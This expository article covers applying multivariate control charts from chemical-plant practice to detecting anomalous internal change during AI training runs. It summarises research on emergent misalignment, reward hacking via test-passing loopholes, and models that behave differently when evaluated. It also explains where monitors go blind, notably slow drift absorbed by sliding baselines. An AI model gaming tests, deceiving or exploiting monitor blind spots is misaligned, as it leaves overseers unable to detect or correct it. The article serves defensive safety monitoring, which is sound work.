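# Multivariate monitoring of AI training runs for anomalous internal change

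## What can change inside a model during training

Multivariate monitoring of a training run means measuring many quantities inside an AI model while it trains and combining them statistically to detect abnormal changes early enough for someone to act on them. Chemical plants have used these statistical methods for decades to monitor equipment with dozens or hundreds of correlated sensors. Research to find quantities inside a model that carry information about its future behaviour is much newer, mostly from 2025 and 2026. No published source describes a complete system that combines the two. Some parts of the subject therefore rest on experiments with models and some on long practice in plants, while others are still only proposals.

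### Weights, activations and checkpoints

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It does this in a series of layers, typically a few dozen. At each layer, the model computes a vector of a few thousand numbers, called an activation, for each token in the text.

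A model's weights change only when someone trains it. Its activations depend on both the weights and the prompt, so they vary between prompts even after training ends. If an engineer runs the same prompt before and after a stretch of training, any difference in the activations comes from the change in the weights. Drift is this difference in activations, measured from an earlier state of the model on the same prompts.

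To measure drift, the engineer needs the model's earlier state, or at least a record of its activations. Developers already save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, partly so that they can restart after a failure. Outsiders rarely see the checkpoints of commercial models, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) announced the release of the training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints for OLMo 2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights.

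Training happens in stages with different objectives. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the successor family, describes these stages in order: pretraining, midtraining, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and midtraining continues this on a more selective mixture. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of prediction to example conversations, which teaches the model to answer as an assistant. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader can be a program that checks a sum or another model that applies a list of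 criteria.

The stages also differ in length. The OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights finished its first stage at step 1,907,359, where each step is one update of the weights. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) continued training from that point and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, every 500 updates in preference tuning, and every 200 steps in reinforcement learning.

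### Healthy curves, worsening dispositions

During pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the number that everyone watches is the loss. For a stretch of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. In reinforcement learning the corresponding number is the reward, the grader's score. Both numbers measure performance on the training task. Neither has any term for what the model would do with a question from somewhere else, and this is where a disposition (a tendency to deceive, say) can change without disturbing the curve.

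In the best-studied example, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it praised Nazis, lied about matters of fact and gave dangerous medical advice. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task is called emergent misalignment.

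Training on wrong answers in fields other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers had no such effect. One would hope to see the loss fall in both kinds of fine-tuning, so a falling loss alone would not distinguish them.

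When a model is trained on harmful data, its misalignment tends to increase as the training loss falls. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared training loss with alignment scores across several models and harmful datasets, and in most cases misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell. They also varied the learning-rate schedule for one model trained on risky financial advice, but found no schedule that meaningfully reduced the broader harm while learning the task equally well. The loss therefore does carry information about misalignment within a harmful run, but anyone who takes a lower loss as good news will misread it.

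*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training loss alone could identify dangerous checkpoints. The researchers measured four models of 7 to 9 billion weights every 10 steps and labelled a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. On datasets kept out of the fitting, a predictor that used only the loss missed 102 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (47.0%) and wrongly flagged 40 of 251 safe ones (15.9%). This was better than guessing but far from usable. A monitor the researchers built on activations missed four dangerous checkpoints.

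Reward has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with graders that favoured inaccurate answers. All but one of their models eventually reached the maximum reward, and misalignment grew as training on wrong answers continued. A developer who saw only the reward curve would have thought the training was successful. Wang and colleagues chose these graders deliberately, and a more realistic failure is reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task as intended. When they examined reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found no broad misalignment, though deception and sabotage of oversight did increase.

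### The example run

The example run is a hypothetical reinforcement-learning run of 20,000 steps, so no result about it is an experimental finding. Every 50 steps, the developer records 12 signals, which are numbers measured repeatedly during training. One might be the gradient norm, the overall size of the correction that training is about to make to the weights. Another might be the mean activation along a chosen direction, over a fixed set of prompts. The run yields 400 measurements of each signal, or 4,800 numbers in all.

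If the developer saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* did for reinforcement learning, the run would leave only 100 checkpoints on disk. To compute the signals every 50 steps, the developer would have to save checkpoints more often or use the live model during training.

### Control charts, and why one per sensor is not enough

A century ago, factories began using control charts to monitor measurements over time. A control chart is a graph of repeated measurements with three horizontal lines. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains that the centre line marks the mean of the process when it runs normally, and the upper and lower control limits are set so that almost all normal measurements fall between them. The chart's developer computes these lines from reference data, which are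 measurements from operation that people have judged normal. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a specific cause, and so is a suspicious pattern inside them, such as 25 points in a row above the centre line followed by five below.

American practitioners usually set the limits three standard deviations from the centre. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a point falls outside the limits by chance 0.27% of the time, or about once in 370 measurements. False alarms are more common with skewed data. In a Poisson example from NIST, the risk of crossing the upper limit by chance is 0.9%, compared with just over 0.1% for a normal distribution.

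One such chart would be tolerable in the example run, with about one false signal in 400 measurements. A textbook chapter, *Multivariate Control Charts*, gives the chance that at least one of $p$ independent charts signals falsely as $1-(1-0.0027)^p$. With $p = 12$ that is 3.2%, so a false signal would occur about every 31 measurements, or about 13 times in the run. The developer could bring the combined rate back to one false signal in 370 measurements by widening every limit to about 3.7 standard deviations, but each chart would then signal only for larger changes.

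Signals are also not independent in most plants, and surely not in most models. Suppose two signals have a correlation of 0.9, so that they normally rise and fall together. At one measurement, the first is two standard deviations above its mean and the second is two below. Both are within their limits, so neither chart raises an alarm. But the gap between them, which normally has a standard deviation of about 0.45 on this scale, is now 4, nearly nine times that. The usual relation between the signals has broken down, and a chart of either one alone cannot show this.

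*Multivariate Control Charts* gives a worked example with 20 groups of four measurements on two characteristics whose correlation is about 0.92. Separate charts of the two characteristics raise no signal, but a combined chart flags groups 10 and 20, where the combination of ordinary values is unusual. The international standard, ISO's *Control charts* (2020), also warns that separate charts can mislead when the characteristics are highly correlated.

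A plant may have "possibly hundreds" of process variables, but a person can really study only two or three charts, according to Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis (2009) in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation*. They explain that monitoring is still feasible because only a few events drive a process at any one time, so many readings reflect the same underlying cause.

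The Tennessee Eastman process, the standard test case, is a simulated chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) counts 52 variables in it, 11 of which are settings that the controls adjust. Fifty-two independent charts would produce a false signal about every eight measurements, so current practice is to condense the readings instead. The monitor in *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical processes with AI agents, reduces 42 features to two statistics and confirms a fault when at least one of them stays above its threshold for three samples in a row. Its reference data are 3,040 samples taken half a minute apart, covering a little over 25 hours of simulated normal operation.

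### What this kind of monitoring is not

Engineers who train large models already watch for crashes and for loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the loss. These faults interrupt the run or show up in its loss curve, and engineers commonly respond by going back to an earlier checkpoint. Emergent misalignment can develop without a crash or a spike. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues studied, misalignment grew while the loss fell as intended.

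Detecting unusual inputs to a finished model is a more closely related problem. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2022) applied multivariate control charts to the internal representations of networks already in use, with their weights fixed, to detect when the incoming data no longer resembled the training data. Monitoring a training run involves many of the same tools, but it keeps the prompts fixed to detect changes in the weights' effects.

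Developers also test a model's behaviour after training, and no internal monitor replaces those tests, but their results depend on the questions asked. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time; the same remark about a road trip produced none. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the instructions asked for answers formatted as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the data.

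Some models can also distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour to match, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Measurements taken during training might catch such a change as it happens, which would let the developer know when it began. But they can have the same problem that Dubiński and colleagues describe, because a monitor also reads activations on a particular set of prompts. If a disposition appears only on prompts involving fish, a monitor using a set without fish may well miss it.

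### Two questions

Monitoring requires deciding which signals to track and how to combine them, so that 12 columns of numbers become one or two that a person can follow, with a known rate of false alarms. The statistician J. E. Jackson, whose criteria Bersimis and colleagues repeat, asked that any multivariate procedure show whether the process is in control, give the probability of a false alarm, account for the relationships among the variables and, if something is wrong, identify the problem. Good statistics can meet the first three criteria, but identifying the problem also depends on which signals are tracked. A chart built on 12 signals unrelated to deception could be statistically flawless and still not help find a model that had begun to deceive.

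## Normal and abnormal change in a system that is meant to change

A control chart needs reference data, so someone has to decide which measurements count as normal. Walter Shewhart, who invented the control chart in the 1920s, sorted variation by its cause. Common causes are the many small influences that always act on a process. Special causes are particular events, such as a sticking valve or a bad delivery of raw material. A process is in control while only common causes act on it and out of control once a special cause does, as Capezza, Centofanti and colleagues explain in *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2024). Engineers set limits from reference data in Phase I and monitor new measurements in Phase II.

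This works well when operators hold a plant steady, because next month's temperatures then resemble last month's. A training run is meant to change the model, so its activations at step 15,000 should differ from those at step 500. Suppose the developer of the example run takes the first 100 measurements as reference data, and healthy learning raises one signal by 0.02 standard deviations per measurement. From about measurement 220 onward, more than half the points would lie above a three-standard-deviation limit even though nothing was wrong.

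In a training run, an anomalous internal change is a change in the model's signals that differs from the change expected at that point in training by more than normal variation explains. This definition applies whether or not the change is harmful. A developer who uses it also needs to state whether the expectation comes from earlier runs, the recent past of the same run, or a prediction.

### The path of earlier runs

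Chemical engineers met this problem in batch processes, where they load a vessel, take it through a programme of heating and reaction, and empty it. Temperatures and pressures should change throughout. Nomikos and MacGregor (1995), in *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes*, worked with data from a DuPont reactor that made a polymer in about two hours. They had 55 batches, with 10 variables measured at 100 intervals in each, and chose 36 good batches as reference data. If good batches had a mean $\bar{x}_{jk}$ and a standard deviation $s_{jk}$ for variable $j$ at interval $k$, a new reading becomes

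$$z_{jk} = \frac{x_{jk} - \bar{x}_{jk}}{s_{jk}}.$$

The engineer measures how far a batch is from the mean of good batches at the same moment, in units of their spread. Subtracting that mean removes most of the expected movement, so the engineer can chart the remainder much as if the process were steady.

The plant valued the charts because they were available during the batch, while the laboratory's quality result usually arrived 12 hours or more after the batch had finished. The charts could not replace the laboratory test, though. Eight of the 55 batches had a final quality measurement well outside the acceptable limit, and three of those eight looked normal because whatever spoiled them did not show up in any of the 10 measured variables. Several other batches ran unusually but still gave acceptable polymer. Nomikos and MacGregor caution that crossing a limit shows only that a batch is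 unusual, which may lead to a poor product.

The method requires comparable runs, with reactors of similar design, the same catalysts and the same operating programme. Every several hundred batches, the plant took the reactor out of service for maintenance and cleaning, which changed how it transferred heat. The model had been built on a seasoned reactor, so it was unsuitable for the first few batches afterwards.

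An AI developer is in a much worse position. There may be only a handful of earlier large runs, and each probably used different data, a different architecture or a different training recipe. The cost of having few runs is easy to calculate. For a normally distributed quantity, the limits that Nomikos and MacGregor place around the reference mean are

$$\pm\, t_{n-1,\alpha/2}\; s\,\sqrt{1+1/n},$$

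where $n$ is the number of reference observations at that moment, $s$ is their standard deviation and $t$ is the critical value of Student's distribution, which grows as $n$ shrinks. With a 1% false alarm rate per measurement, 36 runs give limits of about 2.8 standard deviations. Five runs give 5.0, and three give 11.5, at which point the chart is close to useless. The Canadian pair also pooled neighbouring intervals to steady their limits, which helps when the spread changes smoothly over time.

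Activations are also hard to compare between models trained from different random starting weights, because the models do not use the same coordinates for the same purpose. A mean activation vector from one model therefore can't serve as a reference for the other. Runs that start from a shared checkpoint largely avoid this problem. For other runs, the developer has to compare summary numbers, such as the size of the drift.

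### How a reference ages

Reference runs also go out of date, sometimes abruptly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Within months, the newer models would have fallen far outside limits drawn around the older line.

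The held-out dataset is small, and in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts this. These are also final losses of different models, whereas a reference path consists of signals within runs. But a change of method large enough to bend the loss trend would very likely change the path of internal signals too.

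References for one training stage can go out of date while another stage barely changes. In thezvi's reading, OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and nearly all the progress came from post-training and reasoning. If so, a steady pretraining trend would not have shown that references for reinforcement learning were out of date. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the OpenAI post, that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage.

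### Pilot runs as reference batches

A developer with too few old runs could make new ones with small models, which are cheap enough to train dozens of times, but their behaviour is an uncertain guide to that of large models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute taught four open models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained them with the same reinforcement-learning pipeline. Both Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model, with 20 and 120 billion, did. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of size because the models also come from different families, but it gives little reason to expect that a path from one model will transfer to another.

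Short runs of the full-size model look more promising. With the compute needed for the example run's 20,000 steps, the developer could train ten branches of 2,000 steps each from the same starting checkpoint, using different random seeds. The branches would use the same coordinates and methods as the real run and would give limits of about 3.4 standard deviations. They would cover only the real run's first 40 measurements, leaving the other 360 without a reference. This use of pilot runs is a proposal.

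### A baseline that slides along with the run

A developer can avoid the shortage of earlier runs by comparing each measurement with the recent past of the same run. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, did this for a simulated walking robot trained by reinforcement learning. The robot's software includes a model that predicts how its body will move, and the error of those predictions rises if the physics changes. The error also changes as the robot learns, so a fixed limit would raise false alarms. Yang therefore standardises each new value by the mean and standard deviation of the preceding 100 values, lagged by five so that the newest ones stay out of the baseline. The standardised value $z_t$ enters a running total,

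$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

and the detector signals when $S_t$ exceeds $h$. Statisticians call this a CUSUM, for cumulative sum. The slack $k = 0.5$ drains the total while values are ordinary, and the threshold $h = 8$ means that only a sustained rise, or a very large one, sets it off.

In three trials, the detector signalled 200 to 1,000 frames (two to ten measurements) after Yang doubled gravity, with no false alarm beforehand. The method assumes that learning has roughly settled before the change, and Yang leaves gradual drift to future work. The result is not evidence about language models.

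The method is weak at detecting gradual harmful change because its baseline adjusts to it just as it does to gradual learning. The baseline values are on average about 55 measurements old, so if a signal rises by a constant $b$ per measurement, the detector registers a deviation of only about $55b$, however far the signal has moved since the run began. In the example run, if a harmful trait's signal rises by one standard deviation all at once, the total gains about 0.5 per measurement and crosses the threshold after roughly 20 measurements. If the same rise is spread evenly over all 400 measurements, the visible deviation is about 0.14, well below the slack, and the detector will most likely never raise an alarm.

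A sliding baseline also adapts to abrupt changes. About 105 measurements after a jump, or 5,250 steps in the example run, the window contains only measurements from the new level, which then counts as normal. A lasting fault stays visible if the run is compared with a reference path instead. In most of the abnormal DuPont batches that Nomikos and MacGregor investigated, the statistics remained outside their limits until the end of the batch.

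*DINAMO* (Gavrikov, García Pardiñas and Garfagnini, 2025) describes how physicists at CERN monitor detector data against a moving reference, which they update only with data confirmed good. A developer could likewise keep some harmful changes out of the baseline by adding measurements only after the checkpoint they came from had passed behavioural tests. Harmful changes too slight for the tests to detect would still enter, one checkpoint at a time. The same would happen if an automatic threshold replaced the tests.

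### A prediction of the next measurement

The developer can instead predict each measurement and chart the residual, $e_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$. In plants the prediction sometimes comes from physics. Nomikos and MacGregor, in *Monitoring Batch Processes Using Multiway Principal Component Analysis*, describe systems that combine equations for the reaction with live measurements and test the prediction errors for faults. They note that detailed equations are slow to develop, and that a disturbance missing from the equations can bias the estimates and mislead the diagnosis. Training has no equations of comparable detail for the path of an internal signal, so a developer would have to learn the predictor from data. A second version of DINAMO does this with a neural network that predicts the next reference and its uncertainty from recent good data.

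The predictor's training data matters more than its form. A predictor that extrapolates the run's own recent trend is even worse at detecting slow harm than a sliding baseline, because a trait that grows at a constant rate is perfectly predictable and leaves a residual of zero. A predictor fitted to earlier harmless runs could do better. It might estimate the signal for deception from the step, the learning rate and the reward, so that a large residual would mean more movement towards deception than harmless learning had produced at the same reward. This is only a proposal, and although it is more flexible than a fixed reference path, it needs comparable runs just as much.

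### Changes of training stage

When a run passes from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, its objective and data change, and so does the normal behaviour of most signals. This is much like a change of operating mode in an industrial plant. When a plant switches products or raw materials, the means of its variables and the correlations between them can all shift. Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2020), in *Monitoring multimode processes*, divide the available methods into those that use a single model for every mode and those that use a separate model for each. A single model that is refitted to each new mode can lose what it had captured of earlier ones. Their method penalises changes to the parts of the model that mattered for earlier modes, but it requires some similarity between modes.

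Separate references suit training better because the developer knows the schedule and a run usually passes through each stage once, whereas a plant returns to old modes and may have to infer which one it is in. The hard part is monitoring the switch between stages. Zhang, Zhou and Chen assume that data are steady within each mode and that transitions are quick, and they leave the transitions to later work. Measurements from a training run are not steady in this way, and a sliding baseline has to start again after each switch. Yang's detector waits for 60 measurements before it can signal, so in the example run it would leave the first 3,000 steps of a new stage unmonitored, and the model may well change fastest in those steps. During that time, the developer can at least measure drift from a fixed reference, the last checkpoint of the previous stage.

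### Four hard cases

When a useful ability appears abruptly, a sliding baseline will signal, and under the definition it should, because the change is unusual and someone ought to find out what it is. A reference path can miss such a change. Suppose a signal jumps from 0 to 1 in every earlier run, but at different steps. When half the runs have jumped, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so three-standard-deviation limits lie at −1 and 2. Both 0 and 1 fall within these limits, so the chart cannot flag either value just when it is most needed. For batches of unequal length, Nomikos and MacGregor suggest replacing time with a measured quantity that rises steadily through every batch, such as the degree of chemical conversion, but a training run may not have one that lines up the jumps.

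A reference path is most useful for detecting a harmful trait that grows slowly. In their 1994 simulation of a rubber reactor, Nomikos and MacGregor used 50 normal batches as reference data, then contaminated one of the feeds in two more batches. The fault was not clearly visible in any of the nine variables alone. When the contamination began at the start, the combined charts flagged the batch within the first 15 of 200 intervals. When it began at the midpoint, one combined statistic exceeded its 99% limit at 76 intervals, compared with two in a normal batch.

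That success depended on clean reference data. Capezza and colleagues warn that outliers in the reference set widen the control limits and make later faults harder to detect. If every earlier run made its model slightly more deceptive, the trend would be part of the mean path and would count as a common cause under Shewhart's scheme. Comparing a new run with those runs could not expose it. The developer also needs a fixed limit on how far a trait may move, set from behavioural tests regardless of what earlier models did.

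Harmless fine-tuning poses the opposite problem. Teaching a base model to answer as an assistant may move its activations a long way, and a reference from pretraining would flag every such run. A reference from earlier fine-tuning of the same kind would show how large the movement normally is. But size may still not separate good training from bad, so the choice of signals depends heavily on the experiment described later, which compares matched harmless and harmful fine-tuning.

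Misalignment that follows from reward hacking is harder to detect because the run appears to be succeeding. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) reported that models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's own coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues reproduced the design with open models. The coding tasks had three loopholes: a program could make every comparison return true, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report. The models learned about the loopholes either from the prompt, which asked them not to use any, or from about 70,000 synthetic documents they were trained on before reinforcement learning.

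The replication found cheating reliably in some settings, but misalignment much less reliably. The four most misaligned runs of the prompted version averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% misaligned behaviour across six tests. After training on the documents, two runs of the 7-billion-weight Olmo model reached 12.8% and 10.0%, mostly because of one test, Frame Colleague, where the rates were 65% and 39%. These two runs differed only in their random seed, so a run can differ widely even from a reference run that matches it in every other respect.

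Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models with the loopholes closed, which provided a nearly ideal reference path. But the 7-billion-weight comparison model itself drifted slightly towards misalignment. This made the rise to 12.8% less clearly significant, and one reference run was not enough to tell how much of the change came from cheating.

Their results also affect when a monitor should start measuring. In the 32-billion-weight Olmo model and the 120-billion-weight GPT-OSS model, training on the documents alone raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this in their own work. A monitor that took its reference at the first step of reinforcement learning would have treated that rise as normal. For trait signals, the developer should therefore keep a fixed reference from before training on the documents, alongside the one for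 the current stage.

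## Control charts for many correlated signals

Subtracting the developer's chosen expectation for each signal leaves 12 deviations at every measurement. In 1947, the American statistician Harold Hotelling showed how to combine correlated deviations into a single number. He was working on bombsights (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos, 2006, *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*).

### From one signal to several

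An ordinary chart with three-standard-deviation limits signals when $|x-\mu|/\sigma > 3$. Squaring both sides gives the same rule in another form:

$$(x-\mu)\,(\sigma^2)^{-1}\,(x-\mu) > 9.$$

With $p$ signals, $x$ and $\mu$ become columns of $p$ numbers. The variance $\sigma^2$ becomes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, with each signal's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The left-hand side is then Hotelling's statistic,

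$$T^2 = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu).$$

For uncorrelated signals, this statistic is the sum of the squared standardised deviations. For correlated signals, it gives less weight to joint movements that are common and more to those that are rare.

If the signals follow a multivariate normal distribution with known $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, $T^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom. The control limit for a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is therefore $\chi^2_{p,1-\alpha}$. For a rate of 0.27%, the limit is 9 for one signal, 11.8 for two and 30.1 for 12. The chart needs no lower limit, because a value near zero only means every signal is close to its expected value.

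For the earlier pair of standardised signals with a correlation of 0.9, the formula becomes

$$T^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 1.8\,z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{0.19}.$$

The reading (2, 2) gives 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2, well within the limit of 11.8. The reading (2, −2) gives 15.2/0.19 = 80, far above the limit. Neither signal has passed three standard deviations in either case. The 80 is the square of the nearly nine standard deviations found earlier for the gap between the two signals.

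A $T^2$ value does not show which signals caused it. *Multivariate Control Charts* recommends recomputing the statistic with one signal left out at a time and looking for the largest drops. For the reading (2, −2), leaving out either signal reduces $T^2$ from 80 to 4. This means the fault is in the relation between the signals, so an engineer would look for whatever normally makes them move together.

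### How long a chart runs before it signals

Engineers compare charts by their average run length, the mean number of measurements before a chart signals. It should be long while nothing is wrong and short after a real change. If successive measurements are independent and each has a chance $\alpha$ of crossing the limit, the average run length of a healthy process is $1/\alpha$, or about 370 when $\alpha$ is 0.27%. The number of measurements before a false signal varies widely around that average. At the same $\alpha$, a healthy process has a 24% chance of a false signal within the first 100 measurements and a 34% chance of reaching 400 without one.

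Over the example run, one $T^2$ chart at this rate gives about one false signal, compared with the 13 calculated earlier for 12 separate charts. The expected total of 13 is the same whether or not the monitored signals are independent. With independent monitored signals, the false signals would fall on nearly 13 different measurements, but strong correlation would bunch them into fewer.

Separate charts can still detect some faults sooner than the $T^2$ chart. Suppose the 12 signals are independent and only one of them changes. The other 11 contribute about 11 to $T^2$ on average, so the changed signal has to move about 4.4 standard deviations to bring $T^2$ to 30.1. Twelve separate charts with limits widened to 3.7 standard deviations would detect the change sooner at the same overall false-alarm rate. $T^2$ works better when the signals are correlated or when a fault moves several of them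 a little, and I expect both in a model whose signals all come from the same weights.

### Charts with memory

A $T^2$ chart uses only the latest measurement, so it is slow to find a small change that lasts. A multivariate exponentially weighted moving average (MEWMA) chart smooths the deviations first:

$$y_t = r\,(x_t-\mu) + (1-r)\,y_{t-1}, \qquad y_0 = 0.$$

The chart signals when $y_t^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_y^{-1}\,y_t > h$, where $\Sigma_y$ is the covariance of the smoothed deviations and approaches $\frac{r}{2-r}\Sigma$ over time. The constant $r$ sets the length of the memory, and $r = 1$ reproduces the $T^2$ chart. With $r = 0.1$, smoothing eventually reduces the standard deviation of a signal's random variation to 23% of its original size. Smoothing does not shrink a lasting shift, so a shift of one standard deviation in the raw signal eventually becomes 4.4 standard deviations in the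 smoothed one.

Statisticians find the limit $h$ by simulation. For $r = 0.1$ and an average of one false alarm every 200 measurements, *Multivariate Control Charts* lists $h = 8.66$ for two signals and $h = 22.67$ for ten.

The CUSUM that Yang used on the walking robot also has a multivariate form. In the version by Crosier that Bersimis and colleagues describe, the chart keeps a running vector $S_t$. At each measurement it adds the new deviations and computes the length of the sum, scaled by the covariance:

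$$C_t = \sqrt{(S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu)}.$$

If $C_t$ is at most $k$, the vector returns to zero. Otherwise the chart shortens it by $k$ and signals if the remaining length exceeds $h$. Small random deviations point in different directions and rarely build up, but a lasting shift adds to the vector in the same direction each time. Engineers usually set $k$ to half the shift they want to detect. Bourazas (2026) notes in *Statistical Process Control* that, in the one-variable case, this choice detects the target shift sooner than any other chart with the same run length on a healthy process.

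The table gives average run lengths for a shift of one standard deviation. The one-signal figures come from the software companies JMP and SigmaXL. The others come from simulations by Lowry and colleagues, reproduced in *Multivariate Control Charts*.

| Chart | Signals | Run length, healthy process | Run length after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control chart | 1 | 370 | 44.0 |
| CUSUM ($k=0.5$, $h=5$) | 1 | 465 | 10.4 |
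| EWMA ($r=0.1$) | 1 | 369 | 9.7 |
| $T^2$ | 2 | 200 | 42.0 |
| MEWMA ($r=0.1$) | 2 | 200 | 10.2 |
| $T^2$ | 10 | 200 | 92.8 |
| MEWMA ($r=0.1$) | 10 | 200 | 15.9 |

With ten signals measured every 50 steps, the $T^2$ chart would take about 4,600 steps to detect the shift and the MEWMA about 800. The $T^2$ chart is faster for large shifts. With two signals and a shift of three, it needs 2.2 measurements on average and the MEWMA needs 2.9.

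The size of a shift $\delta$ in several signals is $\sqrt{\delta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$, so it depends on their correlations. In the pair correlated at 0.9, a rise of one standard deviation in both signals has size 1.03. The same rise in only one signal has size 2.3, and if one signal rises by one standard deviation while the other falls by the same amount, the shift has size 4.5. The charts are therefore least sensitive to changes that resemble normal variation. If deception and a harmless trait usually rise together during training, a further joint rise would be the hardest change to detect.

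Extra signals also make the same shift harder to detect, which is why the $T^2$ run length in the table more than doubles between two signals and ten. A developer who knows the direction of the change they want to detect can avoid this. Healy's CUSUM, also in the review by Bersimis and colleagues, projects all the deviations onto that direction and then works exactly like a one-variable CUSUM, however many signals there are. However, it can entirely miss a change in any other direction. It would suit a fault that the developer has already produced in test runs, with a general chart alongside to detect other changes.

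Memory can also delay an alarm. If the smoothed deviations lie on one side of the mean when a fault pushes the signals to the other, the new deviations first have to cancel the accumulated ones. Lowry, Woodall and colleagues (1992), in *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, call this inertia and advise always running a Hotelling chart alongside. The two charts together produce more false alarms than either alone, so the developer has to widen the limits of both to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same.

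Early behaviour matters more for a chart that restarts at each training stage, because the chart has no accumulated history. The covariance of the smoothed deviations starts small and grows towards its settled value. Control limits that follow this growth detect early shifts sooner. For the one-signal EWMA in the table, SigmaXL gives a detection time of 7.5 measurements instead of 9.7. *A General Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (Choi, Lee and Hawkins, 2002) goes further by letting each signal's smoothed value depend on the other signals too. With four signals and a small shift of 0.4 present from the start, the usual MEWMA took 58.5 measurements on average to detect the shift, while the new chart took between 34 and 42. When the shift came after the chart had been running for a long time, the gain was large only if all four signals shifted equally.

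### When one measurement resembles the last

All these run lengths assume that successive measurements are independent, which is almost certainly false in a training run. The weights at step 5,050 are the weights at step 5,000 plus 50 small updates, so a mean activation on fixed prompts will usually be close to its previous value. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. The gradient norm is probably less autocorrelated, because each value depends on a fresh batch of data.

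Wu (2006), in *The Performance of Multivariate Quality-Control Charts for Autocorrelated Bivariate Data*, simulated two signals monitored by charts set to give a false alarm every 200 measurements on average. When each signal had an autocorrelation of 0.5, false alarms came about every 26 measurements for the MEWMA and every 22 for the multivariate CUSUM. In the example run, that would turn about two false alarms into 15 or more. Smoothing works because independent errors cancel, and errors that persist from one measurement to the next cancel less. With $r = 0.1$ and an autocorrelation of 0.5, the smoothed signal has 2.6 times the variance that the standard formula gives.

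The simplest remedy is to raise the limit until simulated healthy runs give the intended false-alarm rate. Wu did this and then shifted the mean. The MEWMA took 115 measurements to detect a small shift, compared with 29 for a shift of the same size in independent data. The multivariate CUSUM took 81 instead of 34. A delay of 115 measurements would take up more than a quarter of the example run.

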